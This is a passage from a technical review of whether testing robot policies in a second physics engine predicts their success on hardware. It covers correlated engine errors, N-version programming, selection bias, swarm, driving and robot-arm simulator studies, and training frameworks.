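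$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 82\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%$$

The table extends the same illustrative example to other correlations:

| Correlation | Bad policy passes both | Bad policy passes B after A | Chance policy is good after a pass in B | Chance policy is good after a failure in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
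| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 47% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, every bad policy that passed A also passes B, so only good policies can fail in B.

When the two engines' errors are moderately correlated, the shared errors weaken the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. With a correlation of 0.5, a pass raises the team's confidence from 50% to only 60%, while a failure still lowers it from 50% to 20%.

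Adding more engines of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because 11% of bad policies exploit an error common to all engines and always pass, while each of the others has an independent 10% chance of passing in each engine. These figures reproduce the 20% and 12% above. About 93% of the bad policies that passed A and B would also pass a third engine with the same error, so another pass would leave the team's confidence at about 59%.

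Nobody has published a correlation of this kind for robot policies, and it would vary with the task. Engines share more errors when a robot stands on flat ground than when it skids across a slippery floor.

### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions decides the output. Some advocates also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any output on which they agreed. Cross-engine validation relies on similar reasoning.

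*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

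The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of tests. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one version from California failed all of those too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures for this pair would have been 0.3.

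About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several programmers, for example, considered only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults while leaving common ones. Both ideas fit physics engines. All three engines had trouble with impacts on edges and corners in the cube tosses, and users are more likely to report odd behaviour if they see it in only one engine.

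Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper limits its conclusion to one application and says the method might still work with more versions.

The tenfold excess can't be carried over to robotics, where shared errors are a greater concern. The radar programs had a correct specification, but rigid bodies and constant friction are only approximations, so two engines can implement them perfectly and still be wrong. Simulators may also share code, whereas the students were told not to. And the radar tests were random, while training searches for behaviour that benefits from A's errors.

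Other differences favour robotics. Engine developers publish many of their contact laws, so a tester can choose engines that differ in a known way instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. Robot policies also fail often enough for testers to count the failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail, but a robot policy that fails in one episode out of ten is much easier to study.

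### Tuning until the test engine agrees

Even when two engines have unrelated physics, they can stop providing independent evidence if developers use engine B's scores to make decisions. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different stages of training. All 20 would perform equally well on the robot, but B's errors make their scores in B vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be about 9 points above the average. If the team picks that checkpoint and reports its score, it will report a gain of about 9 points even though the checkpoint performs no better on the robot than the others.

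The same thing happens when developers tune rewards. A developer sees the robot stumble in MuJoCo, adds a penalty for high steps, retrains in Isaac Gym, and repeats this until the robot walks in both. Some of these changes will improve the gait, but others will only suit MuJoCo's contacts, and the developer can't tell which from the MuJoCo score. Each round of changes therefore selects for a high $e_B$, much as training selects for a high $e_A$.

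Selection can also bias scores in a third engine, C, that nobody has used. If C's errors correlate at 0.5 with B's, choosing the best of the 20 checkpoints in B also raises the expected score in C by nearly 5 points. A team can inherit the bias by copying a published reward that someone else adjusted until it passed in MuJoCo.

Knight and Leveson guarded against a related effect by giving each program a different set of acceptance tests, since a common set would have filtered the same faults out of every version. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their "held-out" data are not blind tests, because they are later parts of the same recordings, which they had inspected during development.

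### Choosing and protecting a test engine

The easiest improvement is to pick a test engine from another contact family. The solver and its version matter here, not the simulator's name.

| Training set-up | Test with largely the same contact law | Test with a different contact law |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab with PhysX | SAPIEN | MuJoCo or Drake |
| MJX or MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo | PhysX or RaiSim |
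| Newton with its MuJoCo solver | MuJoCo or MJX | PhysX, or Newton with Kamino |

Drake is a weaker choice of second engine for testing a policy trained in MuJoCo, because both now use a convex relaxation of contact. Switching solvers within Newton makes it easier to keep the robot model the same, but any mistakes in that model also carry over. Boeing's underwater vehicle needed different kinds of fluid model rather than more engines, which is a practical argument for variety.

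One engine should stay unused until the end. The team can use B freely to choose checkpoints and rewards, then freeze the policy, write down what counts as a pass, and run the policy in C. If the policy fails and the team changes it in response, C becomes another development engine, and the next final test needs an unused engine. Setting up a third engine takes work, so a team with only two can choose checkpoints by their scores in A and save B for the final run. *PolySim* kept MuJoCo out of training for a similar reason, although its theorem assumes that a blend of engines comes closer to reality than any one of them.

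To find errors in the inputs, testers can vary them after the matched comparison. They can change the leg masses by 10%, replace a convex hull with a more detailed shape, or use a measured torque curve for the motors. If a small change within the uncertainty of the robot file makes the policy fail, the earlier agreement depended on the original value. To find errors in the task definition, a second person can write the success check without looking at the reward, and someone should watch a sample of the episodes it marks as successful.

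Switching between rigid-body engines does not remove the assumptions they all share. Knight and Leveson point to hardware designers, who look for ways all their backup systems could fail at once and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the backups different. A robotics team can likewise list what both engines assume and check which of those assumptions the policy depends on. If a humanoid turns by pivoting on one heel, the team should measure how strongly the real robot's heel resists twisting before trusting two simulations in which the heel turns freely.

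## Whether passing a second engine predicts success on hardware

According to Isaac Lab's documentation, policies that pass a test in a second engine are "much more likely to succeed on real robots", but the page gives no hardware success rates and cites no study. There seem to be no published figures on this for legged robots or robot arms. The closest measurements come from swarms of small wheeled robots, for which a second simulation model predicted real performance better than the original model did. It was still a poor guide to which of two controllers would do better.

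### The experiment that would settle the question

A conclusive study would train many policies in engine A, run them all unchanged in engine B, and then test them all on the robot, including those that failed in B. The researchers would set the pass mark in advance and not use B during development. They would then compare the robot success rate of the policies that passed in B with that of the policies that failed.

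Suppose those shares are really 80% and 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers need $n$ policies in each group, where

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 36$$

With 15 trials of each policy, that makes 1,080 robot runs.

Most robotics papers cannot show whether passing a second engine predicts success on hardware, because a policy that fails in the second engine normally goes back for more training and never reaches the robot. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train humanoid policies in Isaac Lab, check them in MuJoCo and then in Webots, another simulator, and only then try them on the robot. If a policy fails at any stage, they may change the motion data or simulation settings and retrain it. This process produced policies that ran on two humanoids, but the paper does not report how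 many policies the checks rejected or how many passed and then failed on the robot.

Without those counts, a useful check can look the same as a worthless one. Suppose ten policies pass in engine B and eight of them work on the robot. The check is useful if only two of ten rejected policies would have worked, but worthless if eight would have. A laboratory that deploys only the passing policies would publish the same result in both cases.

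*HuGo* (2026), in which language models write control code for a humanoid, has a similar limitation because it did not test any programs that scored low in simulation. For each of two tasks, it tried only the three programs with the highest success in simulation, with 15 robot trials each. The best program succeeded in 14 trials on one task and 10 on the other, close to its simulated rate. High simulated scores did not rule out faults on hardware, however. Some of the other programs did worse on the robot than in simulation, mainly because of differences in contact and in how well the robot followed small velocity commands.

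Other papers report no numbers from the robot. Zhao and colleagues got all five of their humanoid tasks to work on hardware, but without a motion-capture system they could measure tracking only in MuJoCo. Yao and colleagues infer "strong potential for sim-to-real deployment" from a successful run in MuJoCo.

Researchers can avoid selection if the robot is small and sturdy. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, used a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. Over ten runs, the best gaits they found in Bullet covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the robot. They then tested 5,500 settings across the full range, good and bad, both in Bullet and on the robot. Each trial on the robot lasted ten seconds, for a total of about 15 hours of walking.

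The two resulting maps looked very different, but many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. Mouret and colleagues also found that about ten robot trials were enough to learn roughly which gaits the simulation modeled accurately. Searching only among those gaits gave better results on the robot than any other method they tried. They used only one engine, but running the same gaits in a second engine would show how often it correctly predicts both good and bad gaits.

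### Measuring how well one score predicts another

The invented example below has six policies. A policy passes in B if it succeeds in at least 75% of episodes, and it counts as working on the robot if it succeeds in at least 60% of trials.

| Policy | Success in B | Success on the robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | Correct clearance |
| 2 | 90% | 85% | Correct clearance |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | Missed fault |
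| 4 | 70% | 75% | False alarm |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | Correct warning |
| 6 | 30% | 10% | Correct warning |

B passes one of the three policies that fail on the robot and rejects one of the three that work, so its missed-fault rate and false-alarm rate are both one in three.

Papers more often report correlations. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the policies in the two tests. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, then

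$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.89$$

Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and here it is 0.87. Both measures would be 1 for perfect prediction, and their values look high even though the test gets a third of its decisions wrong. Neither changes if every score in B is 20 points too low, although such an error could make every policy fail.

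A third measure, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), counts mistakes in the order by how much they matter on the robot:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j\, |R_i - R_j| \times [\text{B orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

where $R_i$ is the score on the robot and the bracket is 1 for a wrong order and 0 otherwise. B swaps policies 1 and 2, which differ by 5 points on the robot, and policies 3 and 4, which differ by 35. The average over the six policies is 13 points, usually written as 0.13. Lower is better.

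A high correlation over a handful of policies can easily arise by chance. With five policies, a random order reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, pools its tasks because rankings of only four methods per task are unstable. But if one task is easy and another is hard, scores will be high for the first and low for the second in both simulation and reality, so the pooled correlation can be high even if the simulator ranks the policies at random within each task.

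### The case for MuJoCo in *Humanoid-Gym*

The common practice of training in Isaac and checking in MuJoCo goes back largely to *Humanoid-Gym*. Gu and colleagues justified using MuJoCo as the test engine by comparing it with a real robot. They made the leg joints follow a sine wave in both, and adjusted MuJoCo until the two curves nearly coincided. They also drew *phase portraits*, which plot a joint's speed against its angle so that a steady gait traces a loop, for the left knee and ankle during five seconds of walking at 0.5 metres per second. MuJoCo's loops looked closer to the robot's than Isaac Gym's did.

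Gu and colleagues conclude that MuJoCo's dynamics are closer to reality, but the comparison was uneven because they had calibrated MuJoCo against the robot and describe no calibration of Isaac Gym. Swinging a leg along a sine wave tests the motor model much more than the contact solver. The phase portraits show only two joints in one gait, with no numerical measure of the difference. These results are reasonable evidence for their calibrated model of their own robot, but little evidence about MuJoCo with default settings or about a different robot.

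The policies walked on flat and uneven ground in MuJoCo, and the method worked on two real humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall. This shows that the procedure can produce a working policy. The paper does not report how many policies failed in MuJoCo, or whether any that passed there made a robot fall, so its results give no error rate for the MuJoCo check.

Later projects have also tuned their models to the robot. Chen and colleagues set torque and speed limits from measured motor curves and calculated the armature of each joint. In MuJoCo, the hip and knee then traced loops similar to the real robot's, both when it walked at 0.6 metres per second and when it ran at 2.0. *Too Much of a Good Thing* chose MuJoCo for validation because it runs on many platforms, needs less computation and works with existing tools. Policies trained with its MuJoCo model transferred reliably to the robot, but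 only after extensive work to fit the model to the hardware.

Which engine is most accurate also depends on the system. In the measurements by Acosta and colleagues, MuJoCo was less accurate than Drake and Bullet for a tumbling cube but more accurate than Drake for a landing biped. A team therefore cannot assume that MuJoCo will simulate its own robot more accurately than another engine.

### Pseudo-reality in robot swarms

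A test engine may not need to be more accurate than the training engine to be useful. The best evidence for this comes from *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022), which collected 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had run on swarms of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. The 45 missions included gathering on a black patch and carrying virtual items to a nest. The earlier studies had run the controllers on robots for other purposes, so a bad score in the second simulation did not keep a controller out of the data.

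Automatic methods had designed most of the controllers in a single simulation model. Ligot and Birattari retested them in a *pseudo-reality*, a second model that stands in for the real world. It ran in the same simulator but had three times as much wheel noise, 18 times as much light-sensor noise and slightly less reliable detection of neighbouring robots. They also tried models with noise settings drawn at random from a range.

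| Model used for prediction | Median error | Better of two controllers identified | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design model | 1.0 | 47% | 0.26 |
| Fixed pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 54% | 0.22 |
| One random model per controller | 0.41 | 51% | 0.24 |

If $\hat\theta$ is the predicted performance and $\theta$ the real one, the error is

$$\left(\frac{\hat\theta - \theta}{\theta}\right)^2$$

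An error of 1.0 means the prediction is wrong by 100% of the real value, and an error of 0.26 means it is wrong by about 51%. Regret is the share of real performance a team loses by choosing the controller with the higher predicted score.

The pseudo-reality roughly halved the typical error in predicted performance. But its predictions about which of two controllers would perform better were correct for only slightly more than half of the 43,520 pairs.

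Almost all the improvement came from neural networks designed by artificial evolution, whose median error fell from nearly 26 to 1. The median error for controllers assembled automatically from ready-made behaviours barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.09. The second model also helped more with large differences between controllers than with small ones. When two controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a human design, it correctly predicted the better one 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the original model. Within a family, each model was right less than half the time.

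If the same pattern holds for robot policies, testing in a second engine should reveal which policies depend heavily on the training engine, but it should be a poor way to choose between two sound ones. Policies trained by reinforcement learning are also neural networks optimised in one simulation, so they probably resemble the group in which the check helped most.

Ligot and Birattari then tested whether the pseudo-reality was simply a better model of the world. They designed 80 new controllers, half in each model, and ran them on 20 real robots. The table shows the average share of their simulated performance that the controllers lost on the robots.

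| Design method | Designed in the original model | Designed in the pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate (combines ready-made behaviours) | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick (evolves neural networks) | 81% | 86% |

The pseudo-reality was probably not closer to reality, since designing controllers in it brought no clear benefit. It predicted better because the controllers had not adapted to its errors. By the same reasoning, MuJoCo and Isaac Gym could each be a useful check on policies trained in the other, even if the engine used as the check were no more accurate.

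Using more models helped a little. Taking the median score over 50 random models reduced the median error from 0.41 to about 0.30 and raised the share of correct choices to 53%. Using 100 or 500 models did not help further.

These numbers may not apply to legged robots or arms. The two models used the same physics and differed only in noise, and an e-puck rolls on a flat floor, where contact errors matter much less than for a walking robot. Ligot and Birattari had chosen the pseudo-reality's settings by trial and error to reproduce earlier robot results on two of the missions. The gap can also depend on the robot. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) compared e-pucks with another robot, the Mercator. EvoStick's controllers transferred to reality better when designed for the Mercator, although its developers had created EvoStick for e-pucks.

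For legged robots, the nearest equivalent is Boeing's biped experiment, in which gaits evolved in several engines worked on the robot more often than gaits evolved in one. But Boeing used those engines to evolve the gaits, so the result does not measure how well a test in an unused engine would have predicted which gaits worked on the robot.

### Two simulators in driving tests

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two complete commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In each simulator, a search algorithm generated 400 dangerous scenarios by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. The researchers then ran every scenario in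 the other simulator.

| Scenarios generated in | Unsafe in that simulator | Still unsafe in the other |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan cases that became safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 became safe because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. The simulated motion had changed, so those cases are not evidence about the warning system. The search also selected scenarios that were dangerous in one simulator, much as training selects behaviour that earns reward in one engine, so some were always likely to be safe in another.

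The difference between 34% and 90% shows that the result of a two-simulator test can depend heavily on which simulator comes second. Borg and colleagues did not test a real car, so they could not determine whether PreScan raised false alarms or Pro-SiVIC missed faults. They recommend using several simulators.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) compared two general driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, with a third that stood in for reality. They called the first two "digital siblings". The third was a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a real 1:16-scale electric car. They tested three neural networks that steer a car along its lane, each with plain simulated images and with more realistic ones. They then grouped similar roads and compared the failure rates for each group.

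| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Dave-2, realistic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The values are Pearson correlations with the failure rate in the digital twin. The combination beat both single simulators in four of the six cases, once by only 0.005. Averaged over all six, its correlation was 0.55, against 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. Combining them mainly protected against choosing the worse simulator, which a team can't identify in advance. Because the twin was also a simulation, it and the two simulators could share errors that a real car would expose.

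Biagiola and colleagues multiplied the two simulators' failure rates, so a road scored as dangerous only if the car often failed in both. This reduces false alarms. For example, on some roads with three curves, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the twin.

The same rule would work badly for a policy trained in only one of the engines. Suppose such a policy fails in 5% of episodes in A, where it trained, and 80% in B. Multiplying the two rates gives 4%, so the policy looks safe. Cross-engine validation rejects a policy that fails in B even if it does well in A, which catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The driving networks, by contrast, were trained on images from all three simulators, so a good result in one was less likely to come from adapting to that simulator alone.

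### Robot arms scored in several simulators

Most recent comparisons with hardware come from research on robot arms. Many of the policies are *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. They learn mostly from recordings of real robots, so they have had little chance to exploit a simulator's flaws. This makes their success on hardware easier to predict than that of policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

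*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced MMRV and SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups. Across six versions of robot policies and three kinds of task, the simulated and real results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. The paper reports that the approach works in both SAPIEN and Isaac Sim, but both simulators use PhysX, so this did not test a different contact law.

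SIMPLER's predictiveness depended on the scene's appearance as well as its physics. The researchers had tuned the simulated arm to follow recorded movements and matched the scene's appearance to photographs. When they varied the appearance at random instead, the correlation fell to 0.78. One policy never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded in 29% of episodes with one of the adjusted versions.

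*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulated benchmarks with 1,115 runs on a real arm. Five policies attempted nine tasks while the researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. The study outlined earlier has 1,080 runs, so its size is practical, at least for arms. The table gives Spearman correlations between the simulated and real rankings.

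| What changed | VLA-Arena (MuJoCo) | SIMPLER (SAPIEN) | REALM (Isaac Sim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Object | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Each benchmark came first in at least one row. SIMPLER and REALM both use PhysX but have the lowest and highest averages, respectively, so the averages do not rank the engines. Cameras, lighting and task details probably account for much of the difference, and with only five policies, some of it could be due to chance.

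The rankings also allow a rough check of whether agreement between two engines predicts results on the real robot. Five policies form ten pairs, which gives 40 comparisons over the four kinds of change. VLA-Arena and REALM ranked the same policy higher in 31 of them, and 26 of those rankings (84%) matched the real robot's results. Alone, VLA-Arena was right in 30 of the 40 comparisons (75%) and REALM in 31 (78%). In the nine comparisons where they disagreed, VLA-Arena was right four times and REALM five times.

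Agreement between a MuJoCo benchmark and a PhysX one was somewhat more reliable than either benchmark alone, but disagreement did not show which was right. Much of the agreement came from one strong policy, π0.5, which both benchmarks always ranked first. Without it, the two agreed on 15 pairs and were right about 11 of them (73%), compared with 63% and 67% for each benchmark alone. These pairs are few and overlap heavily, so the result is only suggestive.

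How well a simulator predicts real success also depends on the task. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), scores in Isaac Lab correlated with real success at 0.65 for pushing a T-shaped block, but only 0.24 for threading a rope. The paper's own simulator, built for soft objects, reached 0.71 on the rope task even without its colour matching. Engine faults can also distort a ranking. In the five-model comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a fix to PhysX brought the simulated ranking much closer to the real one.

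### Rejected policies and the choice of pass mark

The arm studies also include policies that work on real hardware but fail in simulation. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained entirely on real data put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. The same policy had trouble with other simulated precision tasks, in which a first mistake was hard to correct by retrying. The paper suggests the simulator, the controller or the rendering as possible causes.

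*X2Real* still found an overall correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real success rates. This correlation is across tasks for a single policy, so it shows that the simulated results give some idea of which tasks are difficult, but not whether they would predict which of two policies is better.

Even a simulator that ranks policies correctly can reject good ones if the pass mark is too high. *DREAM* (2026) tested three types of policy on two tasks in a simulated reconstruction of the real scene. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, but the simulator still ranked the policies correctly. With a pass mark of 80%, this simulator would reject a policy that succeeds 85% of the time on the robot. A team can reduce the problem by running a policy already known to work on the robot through the same test and setting the pass mark relative to its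 score.

A test can also predict success without predicting safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three arm policies in four settings, in simulation and on a robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task completion but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The kinds of violation looked similar in both. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer. A team could therefore use simulation to learn what kinds of accident to expect, but not to estimate how often they will happen.

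The right pass mark depends on what each mistake costs. If a failure on the robot costs $C$ and a working policy is worth $V$, trying the policy is worthwhile when its chance $p$ of working satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C+V}$$

Suppose a working policy saves one day of retraining. If a fall puts a large humanoid out of action for five days, the policy needs at least an 83% chance of working on hardware to be worth testing there. If a fall puts a small robot out of action for a tenth of a day, a 9% chance is enough, and the team should try many of the policies that failed in engine B.

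To apply this rule, a team has to know how often policies with a given score in B work on its robot. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes RoboGauge, a series of MuJoCo tests that rates walking policies for four-legged robots. It varies terrain difficulty and physical parameters and combines the results into one robustness score. A graded score is more useful than a pass or fail, but to convert it into a probability of success, the team has to test policies with both low and high scores on the robot.

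Teams could collect that evidence gradually by testing a random sample of their rejected policies on the robot, in a safety harness if necessary. Thirty policies would be enough for a first estimate. If nine of them worked, the estimated share of rejected policies that work on hardware would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 49%.

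## Use in training tools and benchmarks

Developers of walking robots often run a policy in a second simulator before they try it on hardware, while developers of robot arms and hands rarely do. The check is easier for walking because there is only one robot to convert, the scene is mostly floor, and many policies read joint sensors instead of cameras. Some popular tools now train in one version of MuJoCo and test in another. This still catches software faults, but it no longer tests the policy under a different contact law.

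### Unitree's training code

Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 and Go2 robots, publishes training code with a fixed four-stage workflow. The developer trains a policy in Isaac Gym (train), replays it there to check whether it behaves as intended (play), runs it in MuJoCo (sim2sim), and then loads it onto the robot (sim2real). The sim2sim stage changes the physics engine from PhysX, which Isaac Gym uses, to MuJoCo.

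A later repository, *unitree_rl_lab*, trains policies in Isaac Lab, and its instructions also include a MuJoCo run before deployment. In that run, the policy runs inside the compiled program that will later control the robot. This works because, according to Unitree, its MuJoCo simulator, unitree_mujoco, accepts the same control programs as the robot. If the simulated robot falls, the cause could be either the engine or the program, and the parity check on the policy software can distinguish between them.

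Unitree also has a version that trains in mjlab, a framework with an interface like Isaac Lab's and physics from MuJoCo Warp. A fork of this code, SafeRoboticsLab's *unitree_rl_mjlab*, lists only three stages: train, play and sim2real. It still recommends testing in unitree_mujoco before using the robot, to prevent abnormal behaviour on the hardware. The user runs the same control program in both cases and changes only the network setting that connects it to the simulator or the robot.

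Both engines in that last workflow belong to the MuJoCo family. A developer who moves from the Isaac Gym code to the mjlab code can run the same MuJoCo simulator as before and see the robot walk, but this is much weaker evidence that the policy works under different physics, because it has already trained on MuJoCo's contact law.

In LeggedGym-Ex, another training framework for legged robots, a sim2sim run tests the policy's robustness and checks the deployment code for mistakes that could make a real robot collapse. The code check is useful even if the physics engine stays the same.

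### LocoMuJoCo's three checks

The 2026 release of LocoMuJoCo, a benchmark for robots that learn by imitating recorded motion, has a particularly thorough set of software checks. It covers nine humanoids, four four-legged robots and three models of the human body, and it runs on ordinary MuJoCo, MJX or MuJoCo Warp. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, describe three checks between training and hardware:

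1. A script confirms that the exported policy reproduces the observations and actions of the training environment, term by term.
2. The exported policy runs in plain MuJoCo.
3. The controller and a simulated robot run as separate programs that communicate through the real robot's own messaging software. The controller therefore has to act on slightly old readings, as it will on the robot.

The third check, which the paper calls sim-to-sim, could reveal a policy that works only when its readings arrive instantly. None of the three checks uses an engine outside the MuJoCo family, so none tests whether a policy depends on MuJoCo's contact law.

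| Workflow | Training engine | Test engine | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, Isaac Gym code | PhysX | MuJoCo | Engine |
| *unitree_rl_lab* | PhysX | MuJoCo | Engine and control program |
| SafeRoboticsLab, mjlab code | MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo | Control program |
| Al-Hafez and colleagues | MJX or MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo | Exported policy, control program and delays |

Al-Hafez and colleagues trained one policy per robot on 40 motion clips, with three random seeds each. In simulation, the AgiBot X2 Ultra failed 1 of 120 clip runs and the Unitree G1 failed 3 of 120. A policy trained on a larger collection then performed a 43-second dance on the real X2 Ultra. The simulated scores show that the policies learned their clips, but not how they would perform in PhysX.

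The speed measurements suggest that a test within the MuJoCo family could catch one physical fault, legs that pass through each other. MJX examines every pair of parts that might touch, which came to 502 pairs on one model of the G1. Limiting contact to the feet and the floor left 14 pairs and made MJX 5 to 9 times faster, while ordinary MuJoCo's speed changed by less than 5%. MJX users therefore have a strong reason to train without contact between the legs. Running the policy in ordinary MuJoCo with all contacts switched on takes little extra computing time and would reveal a gait that relies on the legs passing through each other.

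Some projects succeed on hardware without testing their policies in a second engine. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) describe a four-step process: build the simulation, write the reward, train the policy and deploy it. They put policies on six robot platforms in under eight weeks. One policy for a robot arm turned a block to its target in 30 of 35 trials. These results don't show how many failed attempts a second engine might have prevented.

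### Interfaces that run one task on several engines

In most of these workflows, the developer must prepare the robot and the policy's inputs separately for MuJoCo. Several frameworks reduce that work by describing the task once and translating it for each simulator. According to *PolySim*, HumanoidVerse, from Carnegie Mellon University's LeCAR Lab, keeps the simulator, the task and the learning algorithm in separate modules, so users can switch between Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, so the physics engine changes only when users switch to or from Genesis.

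RoboVerse has a similar interface called MetaSim, along with a data set and benchmarks. In its *Unitree RL* workflow, users train a policy for the G1 in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim and evaluate it in either of those or in MuJoCo. RoboVerse also includes an evaluation script that runs a trained policy in the simulator the user selects in the command. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that ProtoMotions, a motion-tracking framework, supports Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab, Genesis and Newton.

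Brax lets users run a task on any of four physics back ends in one library. One works with joint angles, much as MuJoCo does, another directly corrects the positions of overlapping bodies, a third holds bodies together with springs, and the last is MJX. All four run on the same hardware and use the same task code, so testing across them avoids many of the mistakes made when translating a task between engines. Moving a policy from the joint-angle back end to MJX changes the physics less than moving it from the spring back end to MJX.

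A common interface makes it easy to fill in a train-test matrix, but each simulator's adapter can add its own differences. That may be why policies did so badly when *PolySim* moved them between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim using a similar interface.

*PolySim*'s matrix is still the most informative set of scores from an interface like this, because it covers three simulators used for training and a fourth that was not. Elsewhere, the ability to switch engines has spread faster than the practice of publishing the results. Isaac Lab's transfer scripts and NVIDIA's WBC-AGILE tool also let users run the test, but users decide whether to publish their scores.

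Even detailed comparisons of tools can leave out testing across physics engines. Al-Hafez and colleagues compare six motion-imitation libraries on five features, including support for muscles and tools for real robots, but not support for a second physics engine.

### Manipulation benchmarks use one engine each

Benchmarks for robot arms usually fix the engine along with the task. The table follows the account by Zhou and colleagues.

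| Benchmark | Simulator | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, RoboCasa | robosuite | MuJoCo |
| ManiSkill, RoboTwin | SAPIEN | PhysX |
| RoboDojo, RoboLab | Isaac Sim | PhysX |

Keeping the same engine makes scores comparable from year to year. It also suits these benchmarks because their demonstrations, camera images and success checks all come from one simulator, and some of the checks use values specific to it. RoboTwin skips scenes where its scripted demonstrations fail. In another engine they would fail on different scenes, so the two versions would test policies on different sets of scenes unless the organisers kept only those that worked in both.

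Many teams report scores on several benchmarks, such as LIBERO and RoboTwin. These two use different physics engines, but they also differ in the robot, the objects, the instructions and often the training data. If a team's model scores 95% on one and 80% on the other, the team can learn almost nothing about the physics from the difference. To measure the engine's effect, the team would have to rebuild at least a few LIBERO tasks in PhysX and run the same policy in both versions.

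None of these six benchmarks requires a score from a second engine. Other leaderboards from 2025 or 2026 might, but nobody seems to have surveyed them for this. Requiring a second engine's score would help most when policies learn by trial and error in the benchmark's own simulator rather than from recordings of real robots.

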